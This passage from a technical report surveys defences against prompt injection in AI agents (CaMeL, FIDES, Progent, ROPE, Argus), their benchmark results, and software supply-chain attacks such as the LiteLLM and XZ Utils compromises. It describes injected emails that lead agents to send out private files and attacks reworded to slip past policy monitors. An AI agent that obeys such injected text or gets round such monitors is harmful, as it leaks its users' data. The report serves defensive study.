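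4. The privileged model requests a tool call that uses the name, and the software fills in the actual address as it makes the call.

A hostile email cannot influence the privileged model, because that model never receives the email's text. But the email can supply a false address, which the software will then use.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich addressed this weakness with CaMeL. A model that has read only the user's request writes a short program for the task, a pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Any value the program computes from others also carries their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy does not allow the call, the user has to confirm it. For example, an address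 that the quarantined model took from an email keeps its tag, so the policy can forbid sending a private file there.

CaMeL needs nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL's developers showed that it also has side channels, through which an attacker can learn something private from the program's behaviour. For example, the program might stop with an error only if a secret has a certain value. The interpreter has no forbidden transfer to block, because the program never sends the secret anywhere.

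### Labels on data

Information-flow control labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where the labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set *R* of people who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was, and only people who may read both values (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂) may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of the two.

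The monitor then applies two rules to tool calls:

- Integrity: a call with consequences may run only if it derives from trusted data.
- Secrecy: data with permitted readers *R* may go to a set of recipients *C* only if *C* ⊆ *R*.

A designer can apply the first rule to parts of a call. For instance, the rule might require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text of the message.

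Suppose Larkfield has such a monitor and an employee asks the agent to investigate the latest fault report and reply to the customer. The report is an attack that includes an instruction for the agent to send the customer list to an outside address.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Larkfield's staff |
| The email, including the address in it | Untrusted | Larkfield's staff and the sender |
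| The customer list | Trusted | Larkfield's staff |

The attack leads the agent to propose emailing the list to that address. The monitor blocks this action because the recipient comes from untrusted data. The secrecy rule also blocks it, because the owner of the address is not among the list's permitted readers. Neither check depends on how the email is worded, so rephrasing it does not help the attacker.

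The secrecy rule matters more if the agent attaches the list to its reply to the sender, as in the earlier version of this attack. The employee asked for a reply, so a monitor that checked only the recipient's integrity would let the agent send the list.

The next email is genuine. A customer has changed accountants and asks Larkfield to send its booking records to the new firm, whose address is in the email. An employee tells the agent to follow the email's request. The monitor blocks it again because the address comes only from an email. These two emails are like the pairs of situations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, which an agent cannot tell apart. A monitor with this rule never wrongly allows the file to be sent, but it wrongly blocks every genuine request of this type. The employee can get around the block by checking with the customer and typing the address into the request,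 which makes the address trusted.

If the model read every email directly, all its later actions would count as untrusted and the monitor would block most of them. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it would lower the trust level of the conversation. The agent can ask an isolated model questions about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. To add a meeting from an email to the calendar, the agent first asks whether the email proposes a meeting and allows only a yes or no. The policy may let the agent act on that answer because it is too short to carry an instruction. The isolated model then extracts the date and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar. The planning model never sees these details, but an attacker could still create a false meeting.

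FIDES controls only direct transfers of data. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may infer a little about the private data that influenced the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something private.

### Policies on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model's tool calls but not what it reads. Its policies are made up of rules such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is Alice", and it blocks any call that matches no rule. Since every task needs different rules, a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. An attacker could try to trick that model into loosening the policy, so a second program checks each revision. It uses a solver, software that settles logical questions, to work out whether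 the new policy allows any call that the current one does not. Revisions that only narrow the policy take effect at once, and those that expand it need approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
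3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. The change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails is an attack that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model proposes a rule that allows this, the solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The operator chooses whether the software refuses every expansion, accepts every one or asks a person. On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval, so a person would see few requests, though approval fatigue could still affect their decisions. The approvals in steps 2 and 4 also look alike, since both follow from an instruction in an email.

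### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. The benchmark combines these tasks with injected ones to make 629 security cases. It measures how often the attacker achieves their goal and how many user tasks the agent completes.

Few attacks succeeded against the three systems in testing. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL allowed no successful injections within its threat model and completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Shi and colleagues report that Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on.

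The result for FIDES is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so none of those attacks could arrive in a field labeled as trusted. An operator has no list of attacks to work from and has to determine which fields outsiders can write to.

FIDES also lost many more tasks than CaMeL. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed about 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with the same rules. Some failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and with the stronger o1 model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent doubled from 8 to 16 points. The rules caused other failures by design, and a better model would not prevent those. For example, many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment.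 Reading the file lowers the integrity of everything that follows, so the monitor blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the workspace tasks.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well defences that fix the plan in advance work. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after seeing new data. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival system with more flexible rules, reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence loses little by ignoring all third-party instructions. Real websites contain many helpful ones, such as a request to log in before paying.

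Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to replan and follow at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed none of them with any model. Its attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with automatically improved attacks, leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each environment.

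Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on AgentDyn, try to recover some of these tasks in *ROPE* by making the trusted sources depend on the request. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted input selects which sources may supply each sensitive detail, such as a recipient or a web address. A source can be the request itself, the user's protected records, or a sender whom the user named and the mail system has authenticated. When the agent makes a call, ordinary code checks that the exact value appears in one of the accepted sources.

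One of the benchmark's tasks is to download a document that Lily has shared by email, summarise it and send her the summary. DRIFT guessed Lily's address when it made its plan, then blocked the correct address because it didn't match the guess. Another defence, PFI, hid the addresses from the model, which sent the summary to the user instead. ROPE allowed the email to Lily because the user had named her and the address came from her authenticated message.

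An agent using GPT-4o-mini without a defence completed 46.7% of AgentDyn's tasks when nobody was attacking. It completed 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models, so the absolute rates are out of date, but the comparison shows how much the choice of rule can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

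ROPE would allow Larkfield to send the booking records to the new accountant, provided the employee named the customer in the request. It would still allow this if a criminal had taken over the customer's mailbox. ROPE is less useful when the agent handles the support mailbox on its own, because a standing instruction to help whoever writes in doesn't specify which sender to trust.

### Attacks aimed at the monitor

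Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, warn that most tests of these systems used fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that such tests were misleading for earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent with text that presented the malicious action as a routine, authorised step, hoping the policy model would allow it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the policy model, and ran eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments.

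The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, while the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The milder wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey, as the researchers acknowledge, and they tried only one template. In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

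Ma and colleagues tested Progent further by using AutoDojo to improve each attack over six rounds. On AgentDyn, attacks then succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the three models. Against DRIFT with one model, the rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. The attack success rate against ROPE hardly changed. ROPE's check returns the same result for a given value however the attacker words the surrounding text, whereas Progent and DRIFT both have a language model revise or apply the rules during the task. Progent's solver limits this risk only if whoever approves the expansions rejects the bad ones.

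The quality of the checking code also matters. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote four monitors of increasing strictness and tested each with 33 harmful calls, some of which disguised their details. A list of permitted tools let through 27 calls. Simple checks on the details let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and a monitor that tied each permission to the current task let through 1.

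In a test of the strictest monitor with two small open models on 13 tasks, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attack runs, and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded despite the monitor. All of these came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector did better than the monitor on the same model, stopping every attack, but 10% of attacks got past the detector with the smaller model. The set of attacks was fixed, and the attackers did not adapt to the detector.

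Aljumaily and colleagues also compared, in simulation, monitors with human approval and taint tracking, which marks a session once the agent has read untrusted content. When the attacker fully controlled the model, a human reviewer without a monitor always approved a severe action eventually, because the attacker could keep asking. With the strictest monitor in place, no severe actions got through, and reviewing even minor actions in marked sessions reduced the remaining harm by 62%. However, the simulated reviewer started out catching 90% of bad actions, far more than the testers in Anthropic's study. Adding a person therefore probably helps much less than the simulation suggests, but the limit the monitor imposes does not depend on the reviewer.

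### Enforcement in the kernel

A monitor on tool calls gets little information when the tool is a command line. One command can start a program that reads files and opens connections, but the monitor receives only the command. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that moves the check into the Linux kernel. Argus attaches small programs to the points where the kernel has already resolved which file or address a request concerns. It can therefore distinguish between destinations, which a seccomp filter cannot.

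To judge whether an action fits the user's purpose, Argus works as follows:

1. It captures the user's request as the user types it or passes it to the agent, and ignores anything that arrives in a web page or file.
2. A model lists the files and sites named in the request and what the user wants done with each. Ordinary code discards any item that does not appear word for word in the request.
3. The agent may work freely in its own folder and contact sites that the operator has approved, such as a package registry.
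4. The kernel pauses any other attempt to send data, change outside files or delete files that existed before the session. Ordinary code checks the attempt against the list.
5. If the list does not settle the matter, a second language model decides whether the action fits the request.
6. If the answer is no, Argus kills only the offending process, and the agent can try another way to finish the task.

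Argus also marks any process that reads a sensitive file, along with the processes it starts and the files it writes. A marked process may send data only to a destination the user named, unless the second model approves. This would stop an agent that reads a cloud password with one command from uploading it with another.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with real commands on 126 attack scenarios of their own. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any run.

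| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% |

The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but many attacks still got through. With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped every attack that tried to run the attacker's commands. It failed in 80% of the scenarios where search results led the agent to send out information, because searches and web requests are also part of normal work, which leaves the decision to the second language model. Fourteen of the 49 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which Argus trusts by design.

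On the same scenarios, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 61.1% and 98.2% for Argus. The difference in attacks stopped is eight scenarios on a benchmark that Argus's developers wrote, so the difference in completed tasks is more convincing.

Kernel enforcement would help Larkfield more with the commands its agent runs than with email. Argus's network rules cover addresses and ports, and every reply goes to the same mail server regardless of recipient, so Larkfield still has to check the recipient at the tool call.

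### What the rules leave open

All of these monitors depend on a person or a model writing the right policy. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the average harm from a fully compromised model was 0.69 on a scale of ten with a complete policy. It rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 when the chance was 40%. Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that if an employee pastes text from a hostile web page into a request, the monitor treats it as the employee's own words. In Microsoft's released version of FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted.

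Jobs that properly take instructions from outside remain the hardest to protect, and Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field. Most systems ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the weaknesses of human review. A support desk faces this problem routinely, since nearly all its work begins with a message from outside. Larkfield could still write narrow rules for the most dangerous actions, such as a ban on attachments that contain the customer list, and leave the agent free to decide what to write in its replies.

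That freedom has its own risk. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change what the agent writes, and Argus does not guarantee against false content in a file that the user asked the agent to edit. If a hostile email leads Larkfield's agent to tell staff that a serious fault is harmless, a monitor has no forbidden action to block. The false status report that passed Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor was this type of attack.

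The designs also depend on the tools being trustworthy. Ma and colleagues assume that no tool or tool description is malicious, and Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. A monitor on tool calls would allow Larkfield's agent to run the company's tests, as it does every day, but would not detect what a malicious package did while they ran. Argus could catch such a package trying to send a protected file to an unapproved address, but not altering the code in the agent's own folder.

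## Compromised dependencies and container images

When Larkfield's agent runs the company's tests, it also runs the packages those tests depend on, and strangers wrote most of them. In a supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into one of these packages, and the victims install it themselves. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive packages, gives the classic example of the event-stream incident, in which an attacker added malicious code to one popular dependency and put thousands of other projects at risk.

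Packages also contain accidental vulnerabilities. To exploit one, an attacker has to find a server with the faulty version and get hostile input to it, so a firewall may keep them out, and a patch removes the flaw. Malicious code, once it is running, needs no further help from its author and doesn't require anyone to connect to the server. The newest version of the package may be the one that contains it.

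### The chain of trust

A package passes through several stages between its author and Larkfield's server, and an attacker who controls any of them can change what the server runs. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, cites a catalogue of 107 ways to attack the open-source supply chain, checked against 94 real incidents.

An attacker who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish malware as a new version under the project's name, and it looks like an ordinary update to users.

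The source code usually sits in a repository that several people can change. If an attacker gets malicious code accepted there, the real maintainers build and publish it. The best-known case involves XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) recounts how a developer calling himself Jia Tan spent two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding a backdoor, hidden code that gives its owner access.

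The build system tests the source code and turns it into a release. An attacker who gets code running there can alter the release or steal the publishing passwords or tokens that the system often holds. The source code doesn't change, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack.

The package registry distributes whatever an authorised account uploads. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies heavily on outside researchers to scan them and report malware. An attacker can also register a similar name without touching the real package. *AgentGuard* groups these imitations by whether the name differs in spelling, differs in structure (such as word order) or uses a synonym.

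Finally, the server's package manager downloads and installs the release. If the attacker's code finds publishing credentials on that machine, the attacker can use them to compromise more packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle, which continues as long as each round yields new credentials.

### Why a hardened server runs the code

Many package managers let a package run a script during installation, for example to compile part of itself. Attackers can use the same feature to run malicious code, which may act before any program has loaded the package or anyone has tested it. Other malicious code runs only when a program uses the package. *Setup Complete* cites research that documents three techniques for running code at installation and four for running it later.

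The server handles a compromised package like the operator's own software. The installer runs under the agent's account, so the package's script can read the file with the access tokens, as the agent can.

The defences built around the model don't help much either, because the code can work without influencing the model. A monitor on tool calls checks the command that starts the installation, but the script can then use the stolen token to contact the mail service without making a tool call.

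### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Many agents depend on it, and the machines that run it usually hold credentials for paid services. According to PyPI, it is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the uploads bypassed the project's normal release process, and the source code on GitHub remained clean. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and secrets in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project.

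PyPI writes that the malware ran on installation, but the two versions behaved differently. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file, which ran automatically, as FutureSearch (2026) reported that day. Python reads such files each time it starts, so the code could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

The attack began in another project. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems, and a criminal group had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes of their own that let the attackers in:

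- The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it could receive a compromised one.
- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.

Nobody had to break into LiteLLM's build system, because the project ran the compromised scanner there itself, as a security measure.

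LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. About half of that time passed before anyone reported the malware, and the other half between the report and the quarantine. PyPI's download figures support the longer time. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions combined would have been installed about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions alone were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

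About 260,000 installations would normally take place in 2 hours and 32 minutes, so 119,000 is a little under half. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. An automated build can download the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads doesn't mean 119,000 victims. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM says how many machines lost credentials.

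FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, says the attack also made it harder to warn users. The project owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with junk comments. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the maintainer's accounts.

The maintainers warn that LiteLLM could have been installed as a dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent, so many of those affected may never have chosen it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because that image fixed the version of each dependency. The maintainers told everyone who had installed the malicious versions to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen. Deleting the package was not enough because the attackers could keep using the credentials they had copied.

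If Larkfield's agent had installed the new version of LiteLLM that morning, the malware would have found the mailbox and repository tokens if they were in an environment variable or another place it searched. Without egress control, Larkfield could not have stopped the malware from sending them out.

### Updates that deliver the attack

Larkfield patches promptly, as it should. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) cites research which found that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security problems as up-to-date ones. But prompt patching can also deliver a malicious release within minutes of its publication.

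A series of attacks on npm packages shows how far one release can spread. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes four of them to one group:

| Package | Date of compromise | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| typo-crypto | March 2025 | Not stated |
| debug and chalk | September 2025 | Deceived a trusted maintainer |
| axios | March 2026 | Deceived a trusted maintainer |

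People download axios more than 100 million times a week. In the attacks on axios, debug and chalk, the group published its malware as an ordinary update, and AWS notes that any organisation that automatically fetched the latest version received it. The security company Wiz estimated that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. AWS thinks that typo-crypto, which few people downloaded, was a rehearsal.

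MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* dates the AWS announcement to 29 July 2026. Others had already blamed the axios attack on this group, which is known by several names, including Sapphire Sleet. The new finding was the group's connection to the other packages, which AWS based on reused code, similar methods such as scripts that run after installation, and traces of the servers that controlled the malware. AWS has only medium confidence in the attribution. On 11 August it corrected its account to say that the attackers deceived a maintainer in the debug, chalk and axios attacks, but not in the typo-crypto attack.

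AWS believes the group wants money, and compromising a popular package gives it access to thousands of organisations at once. The group has apparently attacked software for agents too. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*, reports that Microsoft linked Sapphire Sleet to the compromise of Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents.

Operators have reason to install updates quickly, to fix known flaws, but also reason to wait, in case a new release is malicious. An accidental flaw usually becomes more dangerous once it is public, whereas a malicious release is most dangerous in its first hours, before researchers find it and the registry removes it. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 152 minutes, so a server that fetched the newest version once a day at a random time had about an 11% chance of getting one, and a build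 system that did so every hour was certain to.

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks every dependency a coding agent declares and blocks any version older than the latest release. This protects the project from known flaws but can expose it to malicious new releases. If a developer had used YUL with LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March, it would have rejected the last safe version and recommended the malicious one. Waiting a few days before installing new releases avoids this, although security fixes then need an exception.

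### What an image inherits

Container images carry the same risk on a larger scale. An image consists of layers, each of which records the files that one build step added or changed. Developers usually start from a base image, such as one that contains the Debian version of Linux, and add their own layers on top. The finished image includes everything in the base, including any backdoor. Fixing the base later does not change images already built from it, so someone has to rebuild each one.

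The XZ Utils backdoor spread from Linux distributions into container images. Debian, Fedora and OpenSUSE distributed the compromised package before its discovery in March 2024. In August 2025, Binarly found 12 Debian images with the backdoor still publicly available on Docker Hub, the main registry for container images. It also found two dozen more images that other people had built on top of these. Four of those were still their publisher's newest version.

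The true number is unknown because Binarly checked only a small selection of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, and only ones based on Debian. It also stopped after one generation, although people may have built more images on the infected ones.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but the maintainers left them up, saying users should choose current ones. The practical danger is limited because the backdoor works only if the attacker can connect to an SSH service in the container, and most containers don't run one. Hardening helps here because a firewall can block that connection. It would have helped less if the backdoor had reached the SSH service on Larkfield's host, which accepts connections from the internet. Larkfield's key-only login would not have kept the attacker out, because the backdoor tampers with the functions that service uses to check keys.

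### Tags that move

An operator usually requests an image by its tag, a label such as "latest" or a version number. The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time, so the same request may later return different software. A digest, by contrast, is a long number calculated from the image's contents, and it changes whenever they do.

On 22 April 2026, attackers exploited movable tags to distribute malicious images of KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx that scans configuration files for mistakes. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the attackers logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials, pointed five existing tags at malicious images, and created two new tags. The five included "latest" and the tag for version 2.1.20, so an operator who specifically requested that version could have received malware.

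The malicious program still scanned files correctly, which made it harder to notice, but it also encrypted its results and sent them to the attackers. Those results were valuable because configuration files often contain passwords and describe how a company's systems fit together.

Docker noticed the new image within about half an hour. It found no matching release from Checkmarx, and the image's build records pointed to an unfamiliar source repository created the day before. Checkmarx (2026) puts the exposure at 28 minutes. Docker says its records show only a small number of users downloaded the malicious images. It restored the tags, but a registry cannot remove copies that servers and build systems have already stored.

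This attack also began with Trivy. Checkmarx found that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter its GitHub repositories on 19 March. Checkmarx discovered the intrusion four days later and began replacing credentials, but it blames the April attack on cached credentials that still worked. In May, the attackers again used access from the first intrusion, this time to publish a malicious plugin for Jenkins, a program that automates software builds.

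The KICS attack may also have led to a compromise at the password manager Bitwarden. On the evening of the attack, a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line tool was available on npm for about an hour and a half. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports about 334 downloads and says that an automatic update had pulled the malicious KICS image into Bitwarden's build system. That may be right, but the exposure times it lists for the image match those Checkmarx gives for a different compromised component. Bitwarden (2026) confirms a connection with the Checkmarx incident and found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' stored passwords.

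Container isolation did not prevent the KICS attack because the malware could steal data without escaping the container. The operator had given the container the files to scan, and the malware sent out what it found in them. Isolation protects the host from code inside a container, but it does not protect the container's contents from that code. At Larkfield, the contents include the tokens, the repository and the customer list, so a malicious image could take all of them.

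Docker assumes that the KICS attackers needed only stolen credentials and time, not a previously unknown software flaw or a government's budget.

### What coding agents change

The evidence for each of the usual concerns about coding agents and supply-chain attacks is weaker than people who raise them suggest. These concerns are that agents install more packages, choose them faster and get less review.

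*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub repositories. The changes came from pull requests, which are proposed edits that a project can accept or reject. Agents made fewer dependency changes per pull request than humans did (about 1.6 versus 9.6), but they could still install more packages in total by doing more work.

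When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Over the whole study, agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

The difference may not be due to the agents. Singla and colleagues do not know whether the humans and agents were working on similar tasks, and humans may have opened some pull requests mainly to update old packages. The study also counted accidental flaws, and an agent that is worse at avoiding those is not necessarily worse at avoiding malware.

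Sharma and colleagues tested newer models on 60 programming tasks that did not mention any dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Both models chose outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build systems, because they wrote the version from memory. They never did so with npm and PyPI, mostly because they used installation commands that look up the newest release.

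Those two registries carried the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM. An agent that fetches the newest release avoids old flaws, but during an attack it gets the malware. An agent that uses an outdated version recalled from training would avoid a new malicious release, but only by luck. The agents in the GitHub Actions results lacked even that protection because they wrote short tags such as "v4", which an action's publisher can point to different code, much like image tags.

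There is less evidence about review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how people reviewed pull requests from five coding agents. Those from GitHub's Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick ones. But the study had review records only for agents' pull requests, and for as few as 5% of them for Codex, so it cannot show whether people review agents' work less carefully than other people's.

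Even careful review of a pull request comes too late to stop a malicious installation script, because an agent normally installs a package and runs the tests before it proposes the change. By the time a person sees the package's name, the script has already run with the agent's permissions. Human developers also install packages before review, but they may look at a package's page first. According to *Setup Complete*, agents run the installation command without inspecting the package, and no coding agent uses existing security tools beforehand.

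Invented package names are a more speculative danger. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker who guesses the name can register it and wait for someone to install it. AWS calls this an emerging technique and expects it to matter more as agents install packages with little supervision, but gives no figures for how often it works. Wrong names are common. *Setup Complete* reports that a PyPI package that warns users to install scikit-learn instead had 1.77 million downloads in the 30 days to June 2026, though this figure does not separate agents from people.

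AWS also expects attackers to hide instructions in malicious packages to convince AI reviewers that the code is safe. Such a package would combine prompt injection against the reviewing model with a supply-chain attack on the server that installs it.

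## Checking software before it is installed

A coding agent usually installs a package before anyone reviews its work, so Larkfield has to check packages earlier, in the package manager or the registry. Malicious code can pass all three available checks, because none of them establishes that a package is safe. A hash shows that a file is the one someone chose earlier, a signature shows who signed it, and provenance is evidence of who built the software, from what source and by what process.

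### Versions, hashes and digests

A developer can pin a dependency by naming one exact version. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most declared dependencies instead accept a range of versions, including new releases. A lockfile pins all the packages a project needs, including those its developers never named, by recording the exact version of each. SANS, a security training organisation, writes that lockfiles that pinned axios protected their owners during the March 2026 attack.

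A version number doesn't guarantee the same files, because a publisher may be able to add files to an existing release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). It also tells developers that a secure lockfile must include hashes. A hash identifies the exact contents of a file, as a digest does for a container image. The package manager recalculates the hash after each download and refuses the file if it doesn't match the one in the lockfile.

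Checking hashes prevents an attacker from swapping a package for a different file, but it doesn't help if the package was already malicious when its hash was recorded. A project that created its lockfile while the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI could have recorded the malware's hash.

Requesting an image by its digest protects an operator only if the image was clean when the digest was recorded. During the KICS attack, an operator who used a digest recorded before it would have received the clean image. But an operator who had recorded the digest of a backdoored Debian image would keep receiving the backdoor.

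Even a careful review cannot find malicious code that is added later, which can happen when a script does not pin its packages to specific versions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script requested a package without specifying a version. The package's author could publish a malicious version after the review, and the script would fetch it the next time it ran.

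### Signatures and build provenance

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact file, so its value depends on whose key it is. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared five registries. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires publishers to sign every file. npm signs releases with its own key, including malware uploaded from a stolen account, so its signature shows that a file came from npm but not who wrote it.

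Sigstore, a widely used signing system, removes the need for a long-lived key that an attacker could steal. When a build system produces a release, it receives a short-lived certificate from Sigstore that names the source repository, the build instructions file, and the branch or tag. The build system then signs a provenance record. SLSA, an industry specification, describes how to check these records, for example by comparing a new release's record with earlier ones.

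GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) tells users they can verify "where and how your package was built". A package can pass this check even if an attacker has changed its source code or taken over its build. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own authorised build systems. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports a compromised package with valid provenance.

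Missing provenance can still be a warning, because an attacker with a stolen password may upload a release without using the project's build system. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the releases and missed the other 24 because their packages had no earlier provenance to compare. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

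The rule also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of these failures occurred because a maintainer had published a harmless security fix for the semver package by hand, without provenance.

### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing replaces long-lived publishing tokens, the kind stolen from LiteLLM. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and build instructions may publish a package, and the registry gives each approved build a credential that expires within minutes. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's version after the attack.

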